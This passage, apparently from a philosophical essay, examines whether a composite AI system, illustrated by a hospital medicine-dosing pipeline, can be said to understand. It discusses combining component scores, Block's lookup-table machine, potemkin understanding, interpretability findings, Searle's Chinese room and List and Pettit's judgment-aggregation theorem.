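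The last rule assumes that the system can use whichever part succeeds. When two language models recommend different doses, a correct answer from one helps only if something picks it out. Programmers can sometimes run two candidate programs and keep the one that passes its tests, but a nurse has no such test for a dose. Majority voting is another way to choose, but it has its own problems when the parts vote on several connected questions.

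### Two parts that each score 0.90

Suppose the hospital tests the medicine system on 100 questions. The search model finds the right passage for 90 of them. When evaluators supply the right passage for all 100, the language model gets 90 doses right. Assume for now that the language model never gets a dose right without the right passage, so both parts must succeed.

If the errors are independent, we should expect the language model to go wrong on 9 of the 90 questions for which the search succeeded, which leaves 81 correct answers and a score of 0.81. But all 10 of the language model's errors might be among those 90, perhaps because the longest leaflets are the easiest to find and the hardest to read, which would leave only 80 correct answers. Or both models might fail on the same 10 questions, perhaps because the scans of those leaflets are poor, which would leave 90. The pair's score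 can therefore be anywhere from 0.80 to 0.90, depending on how much the errors overlap.

Now suppose the hospital adds a safety check. Two more models separately examine every proposed dose, and software alerts a pharmacist if either model flags it. Each model catches 90 out of 100 dangerous doses. If their errors are independent, the second model catches 9 of the 10 doses that the first one misses, so their combined score is 0.99. If both miss the same 10 doses, the score stays at 0.90. If they never miss the same dose, the score is 1.00.

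Both ranges depend on one unknown number. Let *q* be the proportion of cases on which both parts fail. For two parts that each score 0.90:

score if both must succeed = 0.80 + *q*

score if either is enough = 1 − *q*

Here *q* can be anything from 0 to 0.10, and it is 0.01 if the parts' errors are independent. Shared errors therefore make a pair more reliable if it needs both parts to be right, and less reliable if it needs only one. An evaluator can't work out *q* from two separate totals, so she has to run both parts on the same cases and record which ones each part gets wrong. This matters most for backup and checking models. Two language models that learned from much the same text may well miss the same dangerous doses, and a hospital that assumed independence would then expect a 1% failure rate when the real rate was closer to 10%.

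The right rule also depends on what the evaluator is scoring. When a dose is safe, a false alarm from either checking model interrupts the pharmacist, so both models must be right. If each correctly passes 90 out of 100 safe doses, and their errors are independent, together they pass 81. The same system therefore scores 0.81 for passing safe doses, compared with 0.99 for catching dangerous ones.

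Longer chains are harder to judge. If ten parts each score 0.90 and all must succeed, the whole scores about 0.35 if their errors are independent, but could score anywhere from 0 to 0.90 if they are not. Parts of real systems also make up for one another's failures. If the language model has memorized the right dose for 3 of the 10 questions on which the search fails, the medicine system gets 84 answers right instead of 81, an increase that neither component test would have predicted.

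### Weights in *A Definition of AGI*

A router's weights reflect how many questions each model receives, while the weights in other combined scores reflect a theory. Two published examples have weights of this second kind, though neither combines models. *A Definition of AGI* combines one system's scores for different abilities, and the Digital Consciousness Model combines the verdicts of different perspectives on whether one system is conscious.

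Hendrycks and colleagues define artificial general intelligence as AI that at least matches a well-educated adult in the range and level of its cognitive abilities. They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from over a century of statistical work on ability tests, and give each a weight of 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% in total, and GPT-5, OpenAI's 2025 model, 57%. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing new long-term memories.

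The equal weights imply that speed matters as much as reasoning, even though they look neutral. Within memory retrieval, fluency (such as listing many uses for a pencil) is worth 6 points and avoiding made-up facts is worth 4, but a hospital would surely want avoiding made-up facts to count for more. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) distinguishes the theory, which originated independently, from the later decisions about how to adapt the tests to AI and weight them. The evidence behind the theory supports the list of abilities much better than it supports the weights. Hendrycks and colleagues accept that other weights could be reasonable. They also point out that a system could score 90% while being unable to store any new memories, so they recommend publishing the full profile of scores alongside the total.

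Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, objects that adding up the scores lets strength in one ability compensate for weakness in another. Fourati replaces the ordinary mean with a family of means. For scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ and an exponent *r*:

*M*ᵣ = ((*s*₁ʳ + … + *s*ₙʳ) / *n*)^(1/*r*)

When *r* is 1, this is the ordinary mean. As *r* falls, low scores pull the result down more. It becomes the geometric mean (the *n*th root of the product) as *r* approaches 0, the harmonic mean when *r* is −1, and the minimum as *r* goes to minus infinity. For GPT-5's ten scores, Fourati reports 58 with the ordinary mean, 16 with the geometric mean and 0 with the harmonic mean. One of the ten scores is zero, so the true geometric mean is also zero. Fourati gets 16 by replacing the zero with a millionth, and using a thousandth instead would double the result.

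Fourati's preferred measure averages the results for all exponents from −1 to 1, which gives GPT-5 a score of 24. Fourati supports this measure by noting that versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a reasoning benchmark mainly tests one of the ten abilities and offers little guidance on how to combine all ten.

Testing GPT-5 again can't settle which exponent is right, because the disagreement is about how far general intelligence allows one ability to make up for another. Unlike the designer of an AGI score, engineers using the component-score view can check their combining rule by connecting the parts of a composite and testing whether one makes up for another.

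### Averaging 13 perspectives on consciousness

The Digital Consciousness Model estimates how strongly the evidence supports the claim that a system is conscious. It includes 13 "stances", which range from scientific theories to the informal idea that something is conscious if talking to it feels like talking to a person. In *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026) asked experts how likely it was that language models from 2024 had each of a long list of indicators, such as a representation of themselves. Each stance starts with a one-in-six probability that the system is conscious, which then rises or falls depending on the indicators relevant to that stance.

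For the 2024 language models, the stances' median results ranged from 0.02, for the stance that looks for similarities to living organisms, to 0.57, for the one that looks for complex thinking. Averaging the stances with equal weights gave a median probability of 0.08. Weighting them by how plausible 13 experts found them gave the same result, although the most favoured stance had about three times the weight of the least favoured. Someone certain that a particular stance was correct would get a very different answer.

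In this model a weight represents how likely a stance is to be right, and averaging makes sense because the stances are rivals. The search model and the language model do different jobs, and the nurse needs both, so this reason for averaging doesn't apply to them.

The problem of shared errors does carry over. The model treats many related indicators as independent evidence, and Shiller and colleagues warn that this may count the same evidence twice. They recall Wittgenstein's example of a man who doubts a newspaper story and buys a second copy of the same paper to check it. A hospital makes the same mistake if it uses a second language model to check a dose that both models learned from the same faulty web page.

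Shiller and colleagues decline to conclude that the language models had an 8% chance of being conscious, mainly because the figure depends heavily on the starting probability of one in six. They are more confident in comparisons, such as their finding that the evidence for consciousness is stronger for chickens than for those models.

### Whether a combined score measures understanding

When a combining rule gives the medicine system a score of 0.81, that score estimates how often the system will recommend the right dose. On an ability account, such a score could be evidence of understanding if the questions were varied enough. But testing the whole system on the same questions would measure that ability directly, without assuming anything about whether the parts' errors overlap. The search model's 0.90 isn't a degree of understanding of dosage, so the rule isn't combining one part's understanding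 with another's.

A defender could reply that component scores explain why the system succeeds, and so help predict what it will do with new drugs or new parts. They do, but only because the rule for combining them includes how the parts are connected. The scores alone are the same for the system that reads leaflets before answering and the one that looks for a leaflet afterwards. The component-score view therefore has to be combined with the organisation view to judge any whole system.

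Combining scores also seems to conflict with Delarivière's "no straightforward mapping" condition on group understanding. A simple rule that derives the whole system's success from the scores of its parts looks like a straightforward mapping. Under this condition, the better the rule works, the less reason there is to credit the whole system with understanding. The condition seems too strict, because a clock as a whole keeps time even though a clockmaker may be able to calculate its accuracy from measurements of its parts.

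Component scores are more convincing as a forecast that evaluators can check. If the medicine system's two parts each score 0.90 and every question needs both, the system should get at least 80 of the 100 questions right, however the parts' errors overlap. If it gets only 70, at least one part must be doing worse inside the system than it did on its own test. The engineers should then check the connection between the parts. They might find that the software cuts off the end of each passage before sending it to the language model.

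## Judging the system by how its parts are organised

On the organisation view, the medicine system understands dosage only if its models arrive at the right dose through a process that tracks the facts about drugs and kidneys. A record of correct answers isn't enough to show that they do, because a process that doesn't track those facts could produce the same answers.

### A machine that answers from a stored table

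*Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), by the philosopher Ned Block, makes the classic case against judging a system by its success alone. Block imagines programmers who list every conversation that two people could type in an hour and keep the ones in which one party's replies all make sense. To give the replies a consistent character, they write what Block's Aunt Bertha might say. When a questioner types a sentence, the machine finds the stored conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second line. After the questioner's next sentence, it looks for conversations that begin with all three lines, and so on.

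The machine replies sensibly to anything the questioner types, but Block thinks it has the intelligence of a toaster, because the programmers did all the thinking when they wrote its lines. He compares it with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his moves are not evidence of his own intelligence.

Block concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. By "intelligent" he means having thought or reason at all, and the argument extends naturally to understanding. He doesn't require the process to be like ours. If we had traded and talked with Martians for years and then learned that they process information quite differently, it would be chauvinist to decide that they weren't intelligent. His argument excludes only processes like that of the machine, which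 looks up replies that someone else worked out.

The Aunt Bertha machine is a problem for the whole-system view, because treating it as Aunt Bertha would predict its replies well. It also meets Dennett's test for a real pattern, since a description of Aunt Bertha is far shorter than the list of conversations. The medicine system raises a milder form of the same worry, because when it copies a dose from a leaflet, it was the leaflet's writers who worked out the dose.

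### Whether anyone could build the table

The obvious reply is that no such table could exist, and Block's own calculation supports this. Suppose 10¹⁵ sentences of 20 words make sense, and an hour's conversation takes 100 of them. There are then (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰, possible conversations, which is more than the number of particles in the universe. A table that people could actually build would leave out most conversations, and the machine would fail as soon as a questioner said something its programmers hadn't foreseen.

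Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a journal article written in reply, argues that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what is wrong with the machine's replies, since they are all sensible by design.

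The reply about size is a good point about evidence. If stored answers can't account for a system's success on enough new cases, that success is evidence of something other than look-up. But this is an inference about the process inside the system, so anyone who makes it accepts Block's main point. He says much the same to researchers who would define intelligence as responding sensibly without a search that grows exponentially, since their definition already puts a condition on what happens inside.

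The reply also depends on the size of the subject. Suppose a hospital stocks 1,000 drugs, and the dose of each depends on five bands of kidney function, ten of body weight and four of age. A table of 200,000 rows would cover every case, and any laptop could hold it. The hospital would therefore learn little about how the medicine system works from a perfect score on questions about single drugs. It would learn more from questions about patients who take several drugs at once, because there are over eight trillion ways to choose five drugs from 1,000. Even then, a system could combine a modest table with some rules of thumb. Block suggests that such a hybrid might converse as well as most people.

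### Correct definitions and failed applications

Exams work for people because people misunderstand things in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks that a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will define it wrongly and also write it wrongly, so a teacher who hears a correct definition can be fairly confident about the rest. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, call a minimal set of questions that exposes every human misunderstanding of a concept a "keystone". Let *f*\* be the correct way of sorting examples of the concept from non-examples, and *F* the set of ways in which people might sort them. A set of questions *S* is a keystone if

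any *f* in *F* that agrees with *f*\* on all of *S* is identical to *f*\*.

The guarantee covers only members of *F*. If a language model can misunderstand a concept in a way no person would, it can pass the keystone and still have the concept wrong. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages Grigory Potemkin supposedly built to impress Catherine the Great.

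To find out how common it is, they asked seven language models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models gave correct definitions 94.2% of the time. When a model defined a concept correctly, the researchers then asked it to classify examples, produce new ones and edit existing ones. The models failed 40% of the time at both producing and editing examples. For classification, the researchers report a rate of 0.55 on a scale where 1 means no better than guessing, which means the models answered wrongly in a little over a quarter of cases. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that alternate lines rhyme in an ABAB scheme. It then completed a poem by matching "out" with "soft", and when asked whether those words rhyme, it correctly answered that they don't.

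A model might have a consistent but slightly wrong idea of a concept. To check, Mancoridis and colleagues asked models to produce an example or a non-example of a concept and later asked them to classify what they had produced. Across nine models, the mismatch averaged 0.22 on the scale where 1 is guessing, ranging from 0.03 for o3-mini, one of OpenAI's reasoning models, to 0.64 for GPT-4o. The researchers also had models write new questions on a concept, answer them and grade the answers. The models' grades conflicted with the expected ones at a rate of 0.62 on the same scale. The researchers treat this figure as a lower bound because the test misses cases where a model approves its own wrong answer.

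These rates come from models released in 2024 and early 2025, so they are weak evidence about the models of late 2026. The researchers also relied on examples, not scores from human test-takers, to show that people who know the concepts wouldn't make such mistakes. Their point about exams doesn't depend on the exact rates, though, and it applies even more strongly to composite systems. The medicine system can state the kidney rule perfectly because the search model has just supplied a leaflet that contains it, but the language model may still apply the rule badly to a patient. Stating the rule would be good evidence that a nurse could apply it, but it is weaker evidence here because the two abilities depend on different parts of the system.

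### The statistical explanation of success

Titus (2024), in *Does ChatGPT have semantic understanding?*, explains how language models could succeed without understanding. People write meaningfully, so the positions of words in text correlate strongly with what the words mean. A model trained to predict words can use those correlations to produce text that looks meaningful, without being sensitive to meaning itself. She calls this the Statistical Hypothesis.

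Titus supports this claim with a puzzle about a woman called Linda, who studied philosophy and cares about social justice. People tend to judge that Linda is more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller, which is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. The psychologist Sudeep Bhatia found the same pattern in three models that represent words as vectors. The vector for "feminist bank teller" was closer to Linda's description than the vector for "bank teller". He took this as a sign that people reason in a similar way. Titus replies that words like those in the description often appear near "feminist", so the models could produce this result without understanding what a feminist is.

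She proposes that a system genuinely understands meaning only if the meanings of its internal states, and how those meanings are related, explain what the system does. It isn't enough for the states to carry the information, because an outsider might be able to read information from them that the system doesn't use.

Titus's explanation fits the medicine system's search model, which ranks passages by how close their vectors are to the question's. It is less decisive for large language models, because a model trained to predict words might become sensitive to meaning if that helps it predict them. Titus accepts that experiments on a model's internal causes are a promising way to find out whether this happens, but she didn't think the experiments available when she wrote provided strong evidence.

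A later experiment bears on her condition. Lindsey and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with severe abdominal pain, high blood pressure and raised liver enzymes, and asked which other symptom to ask about. Its leading answer was visual disturbances, a sign of preeclampsia, which the question never named. The model could have gone straight from the words in the question to the answer, so the researchers traced which internal features, roughly the model's representations of concepts, had activated which others. They found a route to the answer through features for preeclampsia. When they suppressed those features, the leading answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a disorder of the bile ducts, the model's alternative diagnosis. The Statistical Hypothesis was attractive because it was simpler than its rival,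 but it is no longer clearly simpler if it also has to explain why suppressing those features changes the answer as a change of diagnosis would.

### Sound circuitry that controls the answer

In *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) base a definition of understanding on evidence of this kind. They argue that a language model is less like a single mind than a jury without a foreman. Many mechanisms of uneven quality contribute to each word. These mechanisms work in stages, leave results where later ones can use them, and may help, duplicate or override one another. Queloz and Beckmann call this polyphony.

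Their central term is "sound circuitry". Circuitry covers features, the learned connections between them, and circuits, which are groups of components that together carry out a procedure such as addition. It is sound for a task to the extent that it mirrors the relevant structure of the subject, so that it would reliably give correct answers if it controlled the output. A model understands what it is doing in a given case when it has sound circuitry, the case activates that circuitry correctly, and the circuitry controls what the model says or does.

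A system can contain the right circuitry and still fail to use it reliably. Vafa and colleagues (2024) trained the model mentioned earlier on taxi routes through Manhattan. Because its predictions implied a map with impossible streets, they concluded that it was very far from having recovered the true street map. Queloz and Beckmann report, from forthcoming work with Freitas, that the model did contain an accurate map. On unfamiliar detours, the mechanism that marks the taxi's position on the map gave too weak a signal, so the model sometimes picked the wrong intersection.

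Even when a model uses the right circuit, other mechanisms can also determine its answer. The argument that all apples are vegetations and all vegetations are institutions, so some apples are institutions, is valid in traditional logic even though its premises are implausible. Researchers found a circuit in a language model that correctly evaluates arguments by their form, but other mechanisms respond to how plausible the content is and can outweigh that circuit.

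On this account, the failed rhyme is not enough to show that GPT-4o's understanding was an illusion. The model explained the scheme and recognised the error, so some underlying mechanism was working. Queloz and Beckmann say that we can't tell from the behaviour alone whether the circuitry for writing rhymes was missing, idle, misapplied or overruled. This is fair, but an evaluator still can't infer from a correct definition that the model will write the poem properly.

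### Depth, hold and scope

Queloz and Beckmann describe a model's understanding along two dimensions. *Depth* is the accuracy and generality of the circuitry behind the answers. *Hold* is how reliably the model recruits that circuitry correctly and the circuitry then determines the output.

A circuit in Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, illustrates depth. To find which month comes eight months after June, the model converts June to 6, adds 8 to get 14, and converts 14 to February. Feucht and colleagues (2026) found that the same 28 neurons handle ordinary sums, months, weekdays and hours. A circuit this general gives more reason to trust the model in new cases than the preeclampsia features do, since they are useful for only one kind of diagnosis.

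Depth and hold are hard to distinguish using test scores. Suppose one medicine system has memorised the doses of the drugs behind 80% of a hospital's questions and always uses them. Another can apply the kidney rule to any drug with a leaflet, but it finds the rule only 80% of the time. Both score about 80%. When a new drug arrives with a leaflet, the first system has no memorised dose to use, while the second should still be right about 80% of the time. Shallow understanding calls for more or better training, whereas a weak hold calls for better coordination of what the system can already do.

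*Scope* is the range of cases and conditions that a claim of understanding covers. The conditions include how much intermediate reasoning the model may write before answering, since a model forced to reply at once may not have room to use what it understands. A claim about one ability does not automatically cover another, so a claim that the medicine system applies the kidney rule correctly needs separate evidence from a claim that it explains the rule correctly.

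### How two rough methods add 36 and 59

Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59 differently from the way children learn at school. According to the research that Queloz and Beckmann describe, one pathway uses stored associations between sums and answers to estimate that the total is around 92. Another uses only the final digits, 6 and 9, to fix the last digit as 5. Together they give 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

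Neither pathway can add, since the first gives the wrong total and the second gives no total. A component test that marked each one on its own answer to this sum would give both zero. Multiplying or averaging those marks would give the pair zero too, even though the pair gets the sum right. Numbers ending in 5 are ten apart, so the estimate only has to fall within 5 of the true total. An estimate of 92 is close enough, but 89 would have been nearer to 85 and produced the wrong answer.

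A weak part of a system need not count against the whole if other parts supply what it lacks. A teacher who finds that a pupil adds whenever a problem contains the word "more" has good grounds for doubting that he understands the problems. But Queloz and Beckmann call the same inference about a language model the *heuristic exclusion fallacy*. It treats a rule of thumb as an alternative to sound circuitry, when the rule may be part of that circuitry.

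Relying on a rule of thumb should sometimes count against a system, however. Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, to decide whether film reviews were favourable. It did well, but it relied on actors' names that happened to go with good or bad reviews in its training data. Swapping in a different name often reversed its verdict, because no other pathway corrected the mistake. By contrast, the estimate of 92 was wrong by 3, but the pathway for the last digit corrected it.

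Claude's sum also shows that a system's account of itself may reveal little about how it works. When asked how it got 95, the model described a correct method (adding the ones, carrying and adding the tens), but it had used a different one.

### Backup mechanisms and the localisation fallacy

A model may have more than one sound circuit for the same task. Researchers who identify one of them, and later find cases in which the model does the task without using it, might conclude that the model doesn't understand what it is doing in those cases. Queloz and Beckmann call this the *localisation fallacy*, because it assumes that understanding must be located in one place.

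Models do contain such alternatives. GPT-2 Small completes "When John and Mary went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", using components that copy the right name into the answer. If researchers suppress one of these components, backup components in later layers take over. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) searched GPT-2 twenty times for a small set of connections sufficient for a task, penalising any reuse of earlier finds. The searches found several sets with little overlap. Three connections at first looked like a common core, but the model could still perform the task without any one of them.

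Ablation, the practice of removing or disabling a part to see how the result changes, is harder to interpret when the system has a backup for that part. Suppose engineers switch off the medicine system's search model and the score on common drugs barely falls. The search model may still have been contributing, because the language model may have read the leaflets when it had them and used memorised doses when it didn't. On a new drug, it would have no memorised dose to use, and the same ablation would make the score fall sharply.

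### From one model to several

All of this evidence concerns mechanisms inside a single model. Queloz and Beckmann distinguish polyphony, in which one apparent mind contains many mechanisms, from cognition spread across several agents and tools. Applying their definition to a composite system therefore needs its own argument.

Part of that argument is easy to make, because the definition concerns what the circuitry does, and none of its three conditions requires it all to belong to one network. For the medicine system, presence would mean that the library contains the kidney rule and the language model can halve a dose. Correct recruitment would mean that the search model finds the rule for the right drug and the right kind of patient. Control would mean that the answer follows the rule even when the language model has memorised a different dose. The version of the system that answers first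 and finds a leaflet afterwards fails on control because the leaflet doesn't influence the dose, though its language model might still contain sound circuitry.

It is harder to show that weak components make up for one another. Inside Claude, the same training shaped both the estimate and the last digit, and it rewarded combinations that gave the right total, but nobody trained the medicine system's two models together. The mechanisms in a transformer also write to a shared internal state that later layers can read, whereas separate models receive only what the software passes on. If the software cuts a warning out of a passage, the language model can't read it from the search model's internal state.

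Compensation between models therefore has to come from the design, and engineers should check for it. Imagine that one model estimates a patient's dose from body weight, with errors of up to 20 mg, and another looks up the available tablets and rounds the estimate to the nearest dose they can make up. If the right dose is 150 mg and the tablets are 50 mg each, any estimate from 130 to 170 mg rounds to 150 mg, so the first model's errors don't affect the result. If the manufacturer switches to 25 mg tablets, an estimate of 135 mg rounds to 125 mg, and the system gives the wrong dose although neither model has changed. The heuristic exclusion fallacy is still a fallacy for composites, but the opposite mistake, assuming that rough parts will fit together, is easier to make.

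### Freeborn's account of distributed understanding

Freeborn (2026), in *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems*, gives an account that allows for several components from the start. An agent understands some property of a target, such as the safe dose of a drug for a given patient, to the extent that it meets four conditions:

- Part of the agent works as an adequate model of the target.
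- That model tracks the property without merely memorising it.
- Stable links, which Freeborn calls bridge principles, connect the model to the target.
- The agent can use the model to derive the property, at least approximately.

The agent may be a person, a machine or an organisation, and the model may be spread across its parts. Freeborn's examples include the reply to John Searle's Chinese room argument that the whole room understands Chinese, and the intelligence services in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, which may understand a war that no individual officer understands.

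The bridge principles matter most for composites. In the medicine system, they include the code that turns a patient's record into text and splits up the leaflets. Freeborn counts such code as part of the agent if its makers fixed it before use, it runs automatically and it contributes to the system's ability. A stronger requirement is that the code and the trained network together form one reliable competence. The natural candidate for understanding is then often the whole pipeline rather than the trained network alone. On this account, software that separates a dose from its kidney warning is a defect in the system that is supposed to understand.

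To detect memorising, Freeborn proposes varying details that shouldn't matter. For a case *c* and an irrelevant change π, the system's prediction *p* should satisfy

*p*(*c*) ≈ *p*(π(*c*)).

The medicine system should recommend the same dose if the nurse changes the patient's name or lists the facts in another order. Freeborn presents this only as a necessary condition, and a system that recommended 100 mg to everyone would meet it. A second test is therefore needed, which is whether the dose changes when the nurse changes the filtration rate from 25 to 60. The system that always recommended 100 mg would fail this test.

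Freeborn also uses compression, Dennett's mark of a real pattern, to tell a rule from a memorised list. By this measure the medicine system contains both. Its library grows with each new drug, but its procedure for halving a dose stays the same length. Freeborn expects most real systems to combine memory with understanding, as pharmacists do.

The condition about deriving answers makes Freeborn stricter than Queloz and Beckmann about circuitry that a system can't use. If researchers recover an accurate map of Manhattan from a model's internal activity, they have evidence that the information is there. For Freeborn, the map counts as part of the model's competence only if the model uses it to produce its predictions. Queloz and Beckmann would describe this as deeper understanding with a weak hold. The two descriptions differ less than they seem, since both imply that a passenger on an unfamiliar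 detour shouldn't rely on the directions.

Unlike Queloz and Beckmann's evidence, Freeborn's account permits attributing understanding to a composite system, because nothing in it confines understanding to one network. It is less helpful as evidence about real composites, because Freeborn concentrates on neural networks with well-defined targets in areas such as geometry, algebra and games. Freeborn leaves language models for separate treatment because they raise the questions of whether they understand language and whether that gives them an understanding of the world.

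### What the view costs

Judging a system by its organisation requires access to its internal workings, which hospitals seldom have because companies that rent out language models over the internet usually keep them private. Even researchers with full access have trouble. The method that revealed the preeclampsia features covers one answer at a time and leaves some of the computation unexplained. It starts with a graph of millions of connections, which researchers prune to a readable size. Most of the findings that Queloz and Beckmann cite come from models much smaller than the leading ones, and nobody can fully reverse-engineer the leading models.

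Defenders of the organisation view reply that researchers can judge whether a model understands dosage by investigating how it handles dosing questions, without examining the rest of the model. They add that findings from small models prove that networks of this type can form sound circuitry. Where no one can look inside, evaluators can test the system with unfamiliar cases, changes of wording that shouldn't affect the answer and changes of fact that should. This reply is reasonable, but it weakens their position. Proving that sound circuitry is possible doesn't show what a particular large model does, and evaluators who rely on unfamiliar cases and changes of wording are again judging the system by its behaviour. The organisation view then only helps them choose which cases to try.

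Judging a system this way also risks excusing too much. If a model's failures can always be attributed to circuitry that was inactive or overridden, no failure will count against its understanding. The safeguard is to require direct evidence of the circuitry before crediting the model with it. Reports should also cover how consistently the circuitry controls the output, as well as its depth, because a nurse gains nothing from a system that contains the kidney rule but seldom applies it.

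Someone who thinks understanding consists in abilities could accept all the findings and still reject the definition. On that view, sound circuitry explains why an ability is dependable, but the understanding is the ability itself. Queloz and Beckmann present their definition as a redesigned concept meant to help people decide when to trust a model, so it should be judged by whether it does that better than rival definitions. One way to test this would be to have some evaluators predict a model's performance on new cases from its circuits, and others predict it from behavioural tests that require the same resources. Queloz and Beckmann describe individual cases in which looking inside a model was informative, but they don't make this comparison.

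A composite system is easier to examine between its models than inside them. Engineers can usually read the messages that pass between models, and can alter one to see whether the answer changes. If the search model retrieves a leaflet without its kidney warning, engineers can see the omission in the logs. If the language model receives the warning and gives the usual dose anyway, they can tell from the logs that something went wrong inside that model, but not what.

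## Whether a system can understand what none of its parts understands

When a hospital adds a new drug to its library, neither model in the medicine system can work out the dose alone. The search model can find the leaflet but can't apply it to a patient, and the language model's training data didn't include the drug. Together they can work out the right dose. If the pair understands how to dose the drug, then a whole can understand something that none of its parts understands. The philosopher John Searle described a case in which such a claim seems absurd.

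### Searle's Chinese room

*Minds, Brains, and Programs* (Searle, 1980) responds to claims about programs that Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale had written to answer questions about stories. In one story, a man's hamburger arrives burnt and he storms out of the restaurant without paying. Such a program could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, although the story doesn't say so, because the program had stored information about what usually happens in restaurants. Some researchers said that it literally understood the story.

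Searle imagines doing the program's work by hand. He sits in a locked room and knows no Chinese. People outside give him three batches of Chinese writing, which they call a script, a story and some questions. They also give him rules in English for choosing which Chinese symbols to hand back, based only on the symbols' shapes. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand a word of the story. He concludes that running a program can never be enough for understanding.

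The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* distinguishes Searle's narrow conclusion, that running a program cannot by itself give a computer real understanding of language, from his broader one, that human minds are not computational systems. Only the narrow conclusion bears on composite AI systems.

One response, which Searle calls the systems reply, accepts that the man doesn't understand Chinese. It holds that he is only part of a system that also includes the rule book, the scratch paper and the stored symbols, and that the whole system understands. On this view, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument*, the example encourages us to focus on the wrong agent.

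Searle answers that the man could memorise the rules and the symbols, do all the calculations in his head and work outdoors. Nothing in the system would then be outside him. He still wouldn't understand Chinese, and Searle concludes that the system wouldn't either, because it "is just a part of him".

### What each side assumes about parts and wholes

In Searle's original Chinese room, the man is one part of the system, so his failure to understand Chinese doesn't show that the whole system fails to understand it. Searle can't insist that a whole never understands more than its parts, because he thinks the brain produces human understanding, and no single brain cell understands Chinese.

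Once the man has memorised the rules, the system is a part of *him*, so Searle needs a different assumption, that if any part of a person understands something, the person does too. Inferences from part to whole often fail. A person whose kidney weighs 150 grams does not weigh 150 grams. The inference may also fail for intentional states, if Horn and colleagues are right that a person's immune system pursues a goal the person knows nothing about.

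Defenders of the systems reply have to assume that a man's head could contain an understanding of Chinese that he can't otherwise use. He could answer a question in Chinese about the hamburger in a story, but he couldn't tell a friend in English what the story was about. Searle finds this incredible. He says the part of the man that handles English knows that "hamburger" refers to hamburgers, while the part that handles Chinese knows only which squiggle follows which. But this describes what the man knows about the symbols, whereas the defenders' claim was about the system.

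Searle's case is stronger when he asks for positive evidence that the system understands. The only reason anyone has given for saying that it does is that a program connects the right inputs to the right outputs, and the dispute is about whether that is enough. The defenders can show that Searle hasn't ruled out understanding in the system, but they need a further argument to show that the system understands.

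Similarly, the medicine system may understand dosage even though its search model can't explain anything, but the pair's correct answers don't prove that it does. On the organisation view, the evidence would come from how the system produces its answers, which Searle's example leaves open. His rule book might be a list of stored replies, like Block's machine, or its rules might track who ordered what and whether it was fit to eat. The second book would give the system a much better claim to understanding the story. Searle would say that neither book produces understanding, since both are sets of rules for handling shapes. But that argument applies equally to a single language model, so it gives no special reason to doubt systems built from several.

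### Three models and two premises

The Chinese room argument depends on intuitions about one strange case. Voting shows more clearly how a group's judgements can differ from those of its members.

Suppose three language models check whether to halve a patient's dose. The hospital's rule is to halve it if the patient's filtration rate is below 30 (*p*) and the drug leaves the body mainly through the kidneys (*q*). The models judge both premises and their conjunction as follows.

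| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | yes | yes | yes |
| Model B | yes | no | no |
| Model C | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each model is consistent, but the majority accepts *p*, accepts *q* and rejects "*p* and *q*". Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. The system's recommendation therefore depends on what the models vote on. The patient gets the full dose if they vote on the conclusion, but half if they vote on the premises and the software draws the conclusion.

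### List and Pettit's theorem

A cleverer voting rule might seem to be the solution. In 2002, Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no rule can meet all of the following conditions when two or more members judge *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the negations of these:

- Universal domain: the rule gives a result for every combination of judgements the members might make, provided that each member's own judgements are complete and consistent.
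- Anonymity: it makes no difference which member makes which judgements.
- Systematicity: the group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition.
- Collective rationality: the group accepts either each proposition or its negation, never contradicts itself, and accepts whatever follows from what it accepts.

The three models show why the conditions conflict. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of votes matters, and that a given number has the same effect for every proposition. Here *p*, *q* and "not both *p* and *q*" each have two votes. If two votes are enough for acceptance, the group accepts all three, which are jointly inconsistent. If two votes aren't enough, the group must accept the three negations, "not *p*", "not *q*" and "*p* and *q*", which are also jointly inconsistent.

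Designers can avoid this result by giving up any one of the conditions. They could give up universal domain if they knew that the models' opinions would always follow a suitable pattern. For instance, majority voting is consistent if an odd number of models can be ordered so that, for every proposition, the models that accept it are all at one end. Nobody can guarantee this for every patient. Giving up anonymity could mean letting model A decide everything, which makes the other two models pointless.

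A more useful option is to let the group withhold judgement. If it accepts only what all three models accept, it will reach no judgement on this patient and can refer the case to a pharmacist. Another option is to give up systematicity by voting only on the premises and deriving the conclusion from them. The designers then have to decide which propositions count as premises, and a different choice could change the dose.

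The theorem rules out combining judgements one proposition at a time under the other conditions, but it doesn't show that a group's judgements are independent of its members' judgements. When the models vote on the premises, the group's judgement on "*p* and *q*" doesn't depend on the models' judgements on "*p* and *q*", but the voting rule and their votes on *p* and *q* still completely determine it.

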